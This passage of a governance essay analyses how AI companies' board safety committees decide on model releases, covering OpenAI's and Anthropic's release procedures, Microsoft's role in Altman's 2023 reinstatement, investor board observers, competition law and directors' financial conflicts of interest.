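| Strict, and no launch without a full report | 60% | 100% | Yes | 60% |

The strict committee on its own stops fewer launches than the friendly one. If the chief executive is its only source of information, the most effective committee is the strictest one that he or she will still talk to. With these figures, knowing the result raises that committee's chance of halting a launch by just under 40 percentage points.

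In the third row, the chief executive no longer controls the information. In the fourth, the launch is certain to be delayed if the chief executive says nothing, so telling the committee improves the odds of launching on time. But a rule requiring a full report works only if the committee can recognise an incomplete one, which is another reason to give the committee its own sources. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to the second row than the fourth, because a launch goes ahead unless the committee or the board intervenes.

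### Does the model justify a seat?

The model is about how independent a board should be, and putting the chief executive on a committee is only one way to make a board friendlier. A seat also doesn't make anybody share information, because the chief executive already knows the test result and can withhold it as easily from inside the committee as from outside. If a seat encourages candour, it does so mainly because the chief executive's vote and presence make a halt less likely, so the company would be getting more information by making the committee less willing to act on it.

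Adams and Ferreira also assume that the chief executive wants the directors' advice. That is more plausible for a board discussing a merger than for a committee deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, if the committee's members know less about the subject than the company's own staff. A chief executive would have little reason to confide in such a committee, however friendly it was. There is more reason to confide in expert members, because their advice is worth having. Kolter is a machine learning researcher, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the SSC, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Their appointments also weaken the argument that only an insider can understand the evidence.

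For an AI company, the most doubtful assumption is that the chief executive controls what the directors learn. Many employees see a model's test results, and at Anthropic at least 200 people must receive the complete version of each risk report. A chief executive can still discourage them from taking bad news to the board, but would struggle to keep a serious result secret for long.

The model does explain one feature of OpenAI's 2024 reform. The company took Altman off the committee and strengthened the committee's powers at the same time. Both changes give a chief executive more reason to be guarded, which makes independent sources of information more valuable.

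### How to get the information without giving a vote

The simplest arrangement is for the chief executive to attend without being a member. He or she presents the case for the launch, answers questions and leaves before the members decide. This keeps most of the benefits of knowledge and speed, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who has to speak while the chief executive is still there.

Private sessions address that problem. The New York Stock Exchange requires the non-management directors of a listed company to meet regularly without managers, and requires the audit committee to meet separately with the company's internal auditors. The exchange requires regular sessions partly so that nobody takes one as a sign of a crisis. A safety committee could likewise end every meeting with half an hour alone with the head of safety, even when there is nothing to discuss. If it asked for a private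 session only when it was worried, the request would alert the chief executive.

Even a routine private session with the head of safety offers limited protection. If the committee halts a launch the next morning, the chief executive can probably guess who persuaded it. The head of safety will speak more freely if the chief executive cannot act alone to punish them, which is a reason to copy the OCC's rule that directors approve the dismissal and pay of a bank's top risk manager.

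A head of safety who reports to the committee still has an interest in defending the safety team's work. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett therefore proposes internal auditors as a separate check. These are employees who examine how well a company manages its risks and who report to the board rather than to senior managers. Schuett draws on a scheme common in large companies, in which the teams that build and sell the product manage its risks from day to day, risk specialists advise and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check the work of both.

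Internal auditors at an AI company might check whether the safety team had run every test the company's rules required, whether the summary given to directors matched the raw results, and whether documented safeguards were operating. They would not usually decide whether a model was dangerous. Schuett argues that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and employees somewhere to take concerns. He also warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the auditors. The last point matters most for AI, because auditors who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one can confirm only that the team ran the tests.

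Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. Its policy requires regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside firm's review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The outside review does not assess whether the company's decisions were right.

The committee could hire outside lawyers and advisers, as an audit committee can, and also employ a few staff of its own. One or two technical staff might be more useful than another lawyer. Kolter runs a university department and the other members have their own jobs and commitments, but a full-time employee could read the test logs, talk to researchers and tell the members which questions to ask. The committee's own lawyers would be most useful in a dispute with the chief executive over whether the committee had the power to stop a launch, since the company's lawyers normally answer to the chief executive.

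All these channels depend on the company producing the evidence. A chief executive can decline to fund a test for fear of what the committee might learn from it, and then there is no result for an auditor or a private session to uncover. The committee therefore needs the power to order tests, a budget, and access to the models. OpenAI's committee can require reports and information from the company's leaders, which is a similar power but less useful if nobody has run the tests.

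With these arrangements in place, a chief executive's vote adds very little that the committee could not get otherwise. Without any of them, the choice is harder, because a committee of outsiders who hear only what the chief executive tells them may perform worse than a mixed one. Even then, the company would do better to set up these arrangements than to give the chief executive a vote, since most of them cost little compared with a delayed launch.

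### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Altman kept most of his authority over releases when he left the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for risks of severe harm, sets out the process:

1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do. If it has reached a dangerous level of ability, they also report on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments, reviews the reports. It can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger safeguards.
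3. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The SSC can review the decision and demand more information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the chief executive or his delegate can renew. The committee may therefore be relying on advice from people who depend on Altman or his delegate for their appointment and renewal. The group cannot block a launch, because either of them can decide without it. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework in April 2025.

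Delegation does not solve the problem either. A delegate who reports to the chief executive knows which answer the chief executive wants, and the framework does not require the delegate to be independent of him.

The committee also has less control over the safety framework than OpenAI first described. In September 2024 the company announced that the SSC would approve the new framework. Under the 2025 version, changes to the framework follow the same process as other decisions. The advisory group recommends changes and the company's leaders decide, under the committee's oversight.

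Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, was still in use in late 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company complies with Californian and European rules, refers readers to Version 2 for details of who decides on releases. The newer document also says that OpenAI will present significant revisions of it to the SSC "for oversight". For EU purposes, it makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, so the SSC is not the only board-level body involved.

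OpenAI also applied the 2025 framework to Astra, the first model it judged to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that the company's safeguards were good enough for release. It does not identify who made that judgement or what part the committee played, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee questioned the decision closely or only received a briefing.

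The committee has more formal influence than the 2025 framework alone suggests. Kolter's oversight became a key part of OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, according to Fortune (2025), and the committee can now halt a launch itself. But it still acts after the chief executive has decided, so its members have to overturn a decision that employees, customers and investors may already be counting on. That is harder than withholding approval at the start.

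### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, staff experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

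Requiring a second person is a safeguard if that person is willing to disagree. The officer's duties include approving releases, checking major contracts against the policy and making sure safety work has enough resources. But the officer is an employee, and the policy has no rule for settling a disagreement with the chief executive. The check would be stronger if the board had to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

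Sending the internal criticism to directors helps with Adams and Ferreira's problem, because the chief executive cannot give the board a confident summary that leaves out staff objections. However, the directors see these objections only after the decision. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, although it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

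When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' AI already poses, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. This makes sense because a chief executive facing a strong competitor will find that argument particularly tempting. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, but the framework does not require a board vote.

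The rest of the time, Anthropic's procedure conflicts with a principle that Sharma suggests for the whole industry. He argues that a chief executive should never be able to go ahead first and explain later, and that anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. Anthropic normally explains the decision to its board afterwards. Directors can still object, and the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

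Anthropic's board has more control over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Employees can report breaches anonymously to a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The board receives a summary every quarter. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it. The policy has no equivalent requirement for complaints about the chief executive, even though he shares the final decision and the other executives work for him.

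## Should strategic investors have a seat or an observer?

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman without consulting it. Altman returned within days, and by then Microsoft executives had given him their views on who should join the new board. Microsoft then had an observer at board meetings for about seven months. The case for giving such an investor a seat or an observer depends on what either would add to the influence it already gets from money, computing and contracts.

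### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Four directors made the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders who held no shares, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but got almost no warning that the board was firing Sam Altman. Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The technology news site GeekWire reported this after reading more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose many of the documents to support his case, so they may exaggerate Microsoft's power.

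By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Nadella publicly offered them jobs. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board took Altman back, according to Windows Central's *Strange Sam Altman saga concludes with Altman back as OpenAI CEO*. In pretrial testimony, Nadella estimated that absorbing them would cost roughly $25 billion. In court in May 2026, he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

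The job offers weakened the directors' position. Employees who resigned would otherwise have had to find new work and give up valuable shares, so some would probably have stayed. The offers meant employees could leave together without losing much, and the board risked governing a company with hardly any staff.

Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to carry on. According to The American Bazaar, he later testified that he had been trying to reassure customers. The directors could still conclude that Microsoft might manage without them. OpenAI announced Altman's return on the night of 21 November.

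### Microsoft's say over the new board

GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes text messages in which Altman, while negotiating his return, asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024.

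Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. Even so, Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the proposed board, which suggests he thought he needed their support.

Microsoft's reasons are more troubling for a safety committee than its success rate, because a candidate's ties to Google or Amazon have little bearing on whether they can judge a dangerous model. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. The SSC draws its members from the board, so an investor that influences the choice of directors can shape the committee without belonging to either.

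### Contracts, money and computing

Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI before the crisis. Under a 2019 agreement, "major decisions" such as mergers, dissolution and changes of structure needed the approval of OpenAI's investing partners, whose votes depended on how much each had contributed. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the total, so Microsoft could block any of these decisions alone. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on that change. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but this was true only of the board.

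The veto over mergers affected OpenAI's charter commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made keeping this promise his main demand in negotiations with Microsoft. In June 2019 he discovered that the agreement let Microsoft block any merger. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, according to extracts in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #16*. Altman told them he did not remember the confrontation that followed.

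An investor can also press for speed informally. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, according to notes Murati made at the time. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and said sooner was best. Charging for a product is not a safety decision, but an investor could ask about a new model's launch date in the same way.

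AI companies also depend on some strategic investors for computing. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the AI companies had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' own cloud services. At least one agreement, whose parties the staff did not name, prevented the AI company from releasing a new model independently before launching it on the partner's cloud. A partner with such a clause could affect the timing of a launch without attending board meetings.

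### Was the dismissal about safety?

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to. It also found that they acted hastily, gave important stakeholders no notice and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

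The review was not fully independent of the settlement that brought Altman back. Messages published by OpenAI show that the two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of that settlement. Farrow and Marantz report that employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. They also report that some directors said doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

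If WilmerHale was right, Microsoft did not override a safety decision in 2023. Nobody knows whether it would have made the same job offers if the board had accused Altman of preparing to release a dangerous model. But Microsoft would have had the same money, technology rights and ability to hire his staff.

### Microsoft and Apple as observers

After Sam Altman's firing, Satya Nadella wanted more warning next time. Jones (2023) quotes him in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* as saying, "Surprises are bad." On 29 November, OpenAI announced that its new board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft.

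Microsoft had pushed for the observer seat on OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*. Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC* identifies the observer as Dee Templeton, a senior Microsoft executive. NDTV reported that the observer could attend board meetings and see confidential information, but could not vote on the choice of directors or anything else. Microsoft held the seat during the SSC's first six weeks, although OpenAI did not list anyone from Microsoft among the committee's members.

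Apple nearly joined Microsoft as an observer on OpenAI's board. In early July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to give an observer seat to Phil Schiller, an Apple executive. Apple had just agreed to connect Siri to ChatGPT but had not invested in OpenAI. In *Nothing Boring About OpenAI's Board*, Siegler, who had been a board observer himself, called this level of access highly unusual because companies normally grant it to investors.

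Microsoft gave up its observer seat in a letter on 9 July 2024, and OpenAI dropped the plan to give Apple one. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings for partners such as Microsoft and Apple and for investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. The meetings would also cover collaboration on safety and security.

Microsoft wrote in its letter that it was leaving because of the progress OpenAI had made under its new board. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer, thought that pressure from regulators had heavily influenced the decision, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*. Both explanations could be true. Microsoft also wrote that the role had given it insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence".

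### What an observer may see and say

An observer's rights come mainly from a contract with the company, so they vary. A director's duty of loyalty generally includes keeping the board's information confidential. Observers have no such duty, as *The Board Observer* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains, so the company has to write confidentiality into the contract. An observer is also free to put the investor's interests first, unlike a director whom the investor nominated.

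These contracts often deny observers access to trade secrets and other sensitive papers, particularly when the investor might be a competitor. A safety committee's most important papers are of this kind, because they describe what an unreleased model can do, how its safeguards work and how attackers might get around them. An observer who can't read them would miss the most important parts of the meeting and have little to do on the committee, but if a competing investor's observer does read them, the investor learns about a rival's next product and its weaknesses.

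An observer's lack of a vote matters less than it may seem. In *The Board Whisperers*, the law professors Packin and Alon-Beck (2024) describe observers who influence boards in other ways. Their longer article, *Board Observers*, says that start-up boards tend to decide by consensus. If the directors talk until everyone in the room seems comfortable, an unhappy observer can delay agreement much as an unhappy director can. The article also raises the possibility of a chilling effect, in which directors speak less openly in front of an observer.

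Observers can also change what a decision appears to cost, without casting a vote. In the invented company described earlier, a 90-day delay would cost shareholders $1 billion. Suppose the cloud company's observer remarks that a delay would make its next investment harder to approve. If the remark leads directors to think a delay would raise the chance of losing the investment from 5% to 25%, and losing it would cost the company $3 billion, the expected cost of waiting rises by $600 million (20% of $3 billion). The remark can have this effect even if the observer didn't mean it as a threat.

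The cloud company could say the same thing by phone, but an observer knows when the committee will discuss the delay, hears which members are wavering, and can speak before they decide.

*It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's* (Meyer, 2024) includes a letter from a retired chair of a listed company, who similarly doubted that a board could have frank, confidential discussions with customers or large shareholders listening. Meyer thought the problem would be worse with two competing customers, Microsoft and Apple, in the same room.

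Microsoft's claim about independence is hard to assess. Its observer had no vote, so the claim is true in that narrow sense. No known record shows that the observer changed a decision, but records would be unlikely to show whether a director stayed silent or softened an objection because the observer was there.

### Would a full seat be better?

A director from a strategic investor would at least owe duties to the AI company, but would have a conflict of interest at almost every safety committee meeting. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, provides computing to OpenAI and builds competing models, so nearly every major OpenAI launch affects it.

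The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which works well when conflicts are rare. A bank director who also owns a property company can leave the room while the board discusses one loan, then return for the rest of the meeting. But a Microsoft executive on OpenAI's safety committee would have to miss the committee's main work.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. OpenAI had no board safety committee then, but one would have made his position harder.

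### Competition law

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, prohibits a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time, as Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* explains. The law is meant to stop a shared director from carrying commercial secrets between rivals or helping them coordinate. Regulators enforce it. In December 2024 the Justice Department announced that two people who sat on the boards of both Tencent and the game developer Epic Games had resigned from Epic's, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*.

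It is less clear whether Section 8 covers observers. Musk's lawsuit alleged that Hoffman's and Templeton's roles at OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that the claim no longer mattered because both had left. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting Musk on two legal points. They argued that Section 8 bars such links "regardless of form" (quoted in *Director Interlocks*, 2025), so an observer may count as a director. They also argued that resigning does not always resolve the problem, because the other company may still hold sensitive information.

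The statement gave the agencies' view of the law and did not decide the case. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* notes that the agencies took no position on the facts Musk alleged. The law firm BCLP, in *Disconnecting companies*, objects that the agencies cited no case for their argument about resignations. The agencies' view still matters to any company deciding whether to admit an observer, because they can investigate and sue. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the filing except for a separate argument about another statute. He became the FTC's chair later that month.

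Even on the agencies' reading, Section 8 would only partly protect a safety committee. It applies only to competitors, so a chipmaker that built no rival models could send an observer, or even a director, however much it wanted a quick launch.

European and British regulators examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The EU dropped its inquiry in 2024 after concluding that it had not, though officials later reviewed AI partnerships more widely. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger, finding that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. A safety committee can still lose its independence to an investor whose influence falls well short of control.

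The FTC staff report of January 2025 found that the cloud companies received confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers, and could use it to build competing products, which is what regulators fear from observers. The report did not determine whether any of the partnerships was illegal. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one partnership allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's teams. Removing Microsoft's observer therefore closed only one of several routes by which such information could reach an investor. The FTC also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 that included its AI investments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025).

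### The case for involving investors

The simplest argument for involving investors is that they can lose their money. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft's return on OpenAI could easily have been zero, and that supplying OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams. Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed guardians rests on a similar concern for those who supply the capital.

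Investors can also help a board monitor managers, which OpenAI's old board badly needed. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Microsoft, by contrast, had engineers who understood the technology and a chief executive who could text Altman for subscriber numbers. Packin and Alon-Beck, in *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, see observers as a way to combine strategic oversight with knowledge of daily operations.

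A third argument is that a committee that wants to halt a launch needs to know what the company's largest partner will do. The directors did not foresee how Microsoft or the staff would react to the dismissal. If they had spoken to Microsoft first, they might have learned that they could not sustain the decision, or persuaded Microsoft not to hire the people who left.

These are good reasons to talk to investors, but weaker reasons to give them a place on a safety committee. An investor's potential gain can be much larger than its potential loss. In January 2023 Smith told Microsoft's board that its $13 billion investment could return $92 billion. If the only possible results were $92 billion and nothing, the investment would break even on average with a 14% chance of success. An investor in that position can reasonably favour a lot of risk. The computing deals reduce its potential loss further.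 One cloud company told FTC investigators that if its partner failed, it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself.

In one respect, though, a strategic investor has more reason to worry about accidents than a purely financial investor, such as a venture capital fund, with the same shares. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so after an accident it could lose customers and face lawsuits as well as lose its investment. It is also a far larger company than OpenAI and could pay more in damages.

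### The joint deployment safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried joint safety reviews. Their Deployment Safety Board was a review panel for the two companies, not part of either company's board of directors. According to Microsoft's 2023 account of its safety policies, the companies established the panel's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. A model that reached one of these levels needed a review before its first release, or before either company put it into a product. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

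A shared panel makes sense when two companies launch the same model. OpenAI's staff know how they trained it, and Microsoft's staff know how millions of people will use it in a search engine or an office program. OpenAI's directors could not easily review Microsoft's products on their own.

But Microsoft bypassed the panel at least once, in 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without completing the required review. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises Farrow and Marantz's investigation. Microsoft at first denied the account but later confirmed it.

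Altman had briefed OpenAI's directors for hours without mentioning it. McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that people had "completely ignored" it.

Microsoft also launched its Bing chatbot in early 2023 despite warnings from OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. In both cases the AI company urged caution and its investor went ahead, although Microsoft had more to lose from a scandal.

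The panel may still have been useful despite the one known breach. It reviewed other models, but too little is public to judge what those reviews achieved. Without it, Microsoft could still have used OpenAI's technology under its licence, with less scrutiny. The India test shows that a partner's product teams may not wait for the result of a shared review. It also shows that directors need to hear about a breach from someone other than the chief executive.

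### How to hear investors without giving them a place

Technical staff from both companies can keep reviewing shared products while the board safety committee meets without the investor. The committee can still invite a partner to discuss a particular subject, then ask it to leave. Even the retired chair who wrote to Meyer thought it was fine to consult customers on a defined topic for a limited time.

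Such a meeting could make a delay cheaper. In the invented example, $400 million of the $1 billion cost of waiting came from reserved computing that would sit idle. If the cloud company agreed to postpone the reservation by 90 days at no charge, waiting would cost $600 million. The committee would need to tell the cloud company how long the delay might last, but not how an attacker could use the model against a power grid.

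The company should also keep investors out of the selection of committee members. If a large investor comments on candidates anyway, the board could record the comments and the investor's reasons. For example, a note that Microsoft had opposed Greene because of her ties to Google would have made it easier to see whose interests the objection served.

Contracts with strategic investors need at least as much attention as who attends board meetings. An AI company could insist that a safety delay does not trigger penalties or let an investor withhold promised money. It could also require partners to obey any halt its safety committee orders, including a halt to tests with outside users. OpenAI's position in such negotiations has improved. Its 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the company and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over new computing contracts, and within a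 week OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. But OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology run through 2032.

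## Do shares or business ties disqualify a director?

A board safety committee without strategic investors can still include directors with financial interests in the AI company, such as owning its shares or running a business that buys from it or sells to it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. OpenAI describes five of those six as independent.

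Stock exchange rules allow directors to own large stakes and limit business dealings only above set amounts, so they do not settle whether these ties should disqualify someone from a safety committee. How much a tie matters depends on how a safety decision would affect the director's finances.

### Shares

A hypothetical director earns $300,000 a year for board work and holds $20 million of the company's shares. If the committee voted for a delay that cut the share price by 5%, it would cost the director $1 million, more than three years' fees.

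This assumes that the director cannot sell before the share price falls, that the price stays down until the director sells, and that the fee is the same either way. If the price recovers once the model launches, a director who waits until then to sell loses nothing.

The loss also matters less to a richer director. It is 4% of the wealth of someone worth $25 million, but only 0.1% for someone worth $1 billion. A rule based only on the dollar value of the shares would treat the two alike.

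Shares also give the director some reason for caution, because an accident would lower their price. If launching now might cause an accident that halves the share price, the director could lose $10 million. The delay would prevent the accident but cost the director $1 million, so it makes financial sense for the director only if the chance of an accident is above 10%. At 5%, the director does better on average by launching, although few people who depend on a power grid would accept a 5% chance of losing it.

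### Options

Young companies often pay people in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options can reward risk in a way that shares do not.

Suppose the company's shares trade at $100. A risky release would be equally likely to send them to $140 or $60, while a delay would leave them at $100. The table shows what three holdings would be worth.

| Holding | Release goes well | Release goes badly | Average after release | After a delay |
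|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $140 | $60 | $100 | $100 |
| Option to buy at $100 | $40 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Option to buy at $10 | $130 | $50 | $90 | $90 |

The shareholder does equally well on average from the release or the delay. The holder of an option to buy at $100 expects $20 from the release and nothing from the delay, because the holder gains if the price rises but can let the option lapse if it falls.

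The option holder would still want to launch even if the release had only a 10% chance of going well, because the option would be worth $4 on average. A share would be worth $68 on average, a loss of $32.

These figures assume that the holders care only about the average result and that the options expire soon after the decision. A cautious shareholder would prefer the certain $100. If the delay only postponed the same gamble, an option holder with several more years left would have little reason to hurry.

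The last row of the table matters for long-serving directors, because an option to buy at $10, granted when the company was small, behaves much like a share. A company deciding who can join its safety committee therefore needs to know the exercise price of a candidate's options as well as their number.

### Interests in other companies

A stake in a rival can reverse a director's incentives. Suppose the director with $20 million of shares also owns $40 million of shares in a competing AI company, whose share price would rise by 3% if the launch were delayed. The director would lose $1 million on the first holding and gain $1.2 million on the second, a net gain of $200,000. Colleagues who knew only about the first holding would expect the director to oppose the delay.

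A director who owns shares in a supplier benefits mostly from the AI company's growth. A chipmaker may lose nothing from a 90-day delay if the AI company has already committed to buying its chips, but it would lose a lot if the company slowed down for years. The director also has a conflict of interest whenever the company chooses its suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after restructuring. Sam Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held Cerebras shares.

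A director who runs one of the AI company's customers must also be loyal to that customer's shareholders. How much this affects a safety vote depends on how badly the customer needs the next model. A software firm that has built its main product on the model could lose a large part of its income if the launch slips, while a bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions can carry on with the old one.

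A director can also receive money from the chief executive personally, which a test that counted only payments from the company would not cover. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's private wealth, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Two years later Brockman was chairman of the board that oversaw Altman.

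### OpenAI's 2019 rule

OpenAI once had a stricter rule than the stock exchanges on directors' shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, so that it could raise billions of dollars for computing and offer its staff equity. OpenAI (2019) announced two limits on the directors of the nonprofit:

1. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time.
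2. Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Decisions about paying out profits always counted as such.

The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three members (Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) were employees, and they alone could have reached that limit.

The rule would have let the director who stood to lose $1 million stay on the board and join the discussion, but not vote on the delay if it set investors' interests against the mission. Because the rule also limited directors with stakes to a minority of the board, enough others would remain to decide.

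But the announcement did not specify who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict. The restriction also covered only stakes in the partnership, so a director could own part of a supplier or run a company that was a customer and still vote on everything. A charitable foundation belonging to Reid Hoffman, then a director, had invested in the partnership, and the announcement did not specify whether that kind of stake counted.

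The partnership's equity ceased to exist in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC with ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's current description of its governance, does not limit how many directors may own shares or bar those who do from voting. If such a limit survives, it is in a conflict of interest policy whose details OpenAI has not disclosed. Critics had argued that the nonprofit was required to have such limits. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* described a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors and to restrict private interests carefully.

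### Who judges independence at OpenAI?

The closest replacement for the 2019 rule is paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that persuaded California not to oppose the restructuring. It requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Employees and managers cannot count as independent. Any other director does if, "in the determination of the PBC Board", they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement.

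The test is demanding because a tie disqualifies a director if it *could* compromise his or her judgement, even if it never has. But the board applies this test to its own members. The paragraph sets no dollar limits, unlike the stock exchanges' tests. It also does not require the board to publish its reasons or to make directors leave while their colleagues consider their ties.

Directors who judge one another have good reason to be lenient, because each may need leniency in return. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing an outside lawyer's opinion on each director's independence. It could also let Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano decide, since they sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, although they would still be judging people they work with.

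Paragraph 15 covers the PBC's board but not the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation. Another paragraph requires the PBC's audit and risk, pay, and nominations committees to consist entirely of independent directors. The SSC can halt a model, but the agreement does not apply that requirement to it, and it has no general rule against members with business ties.

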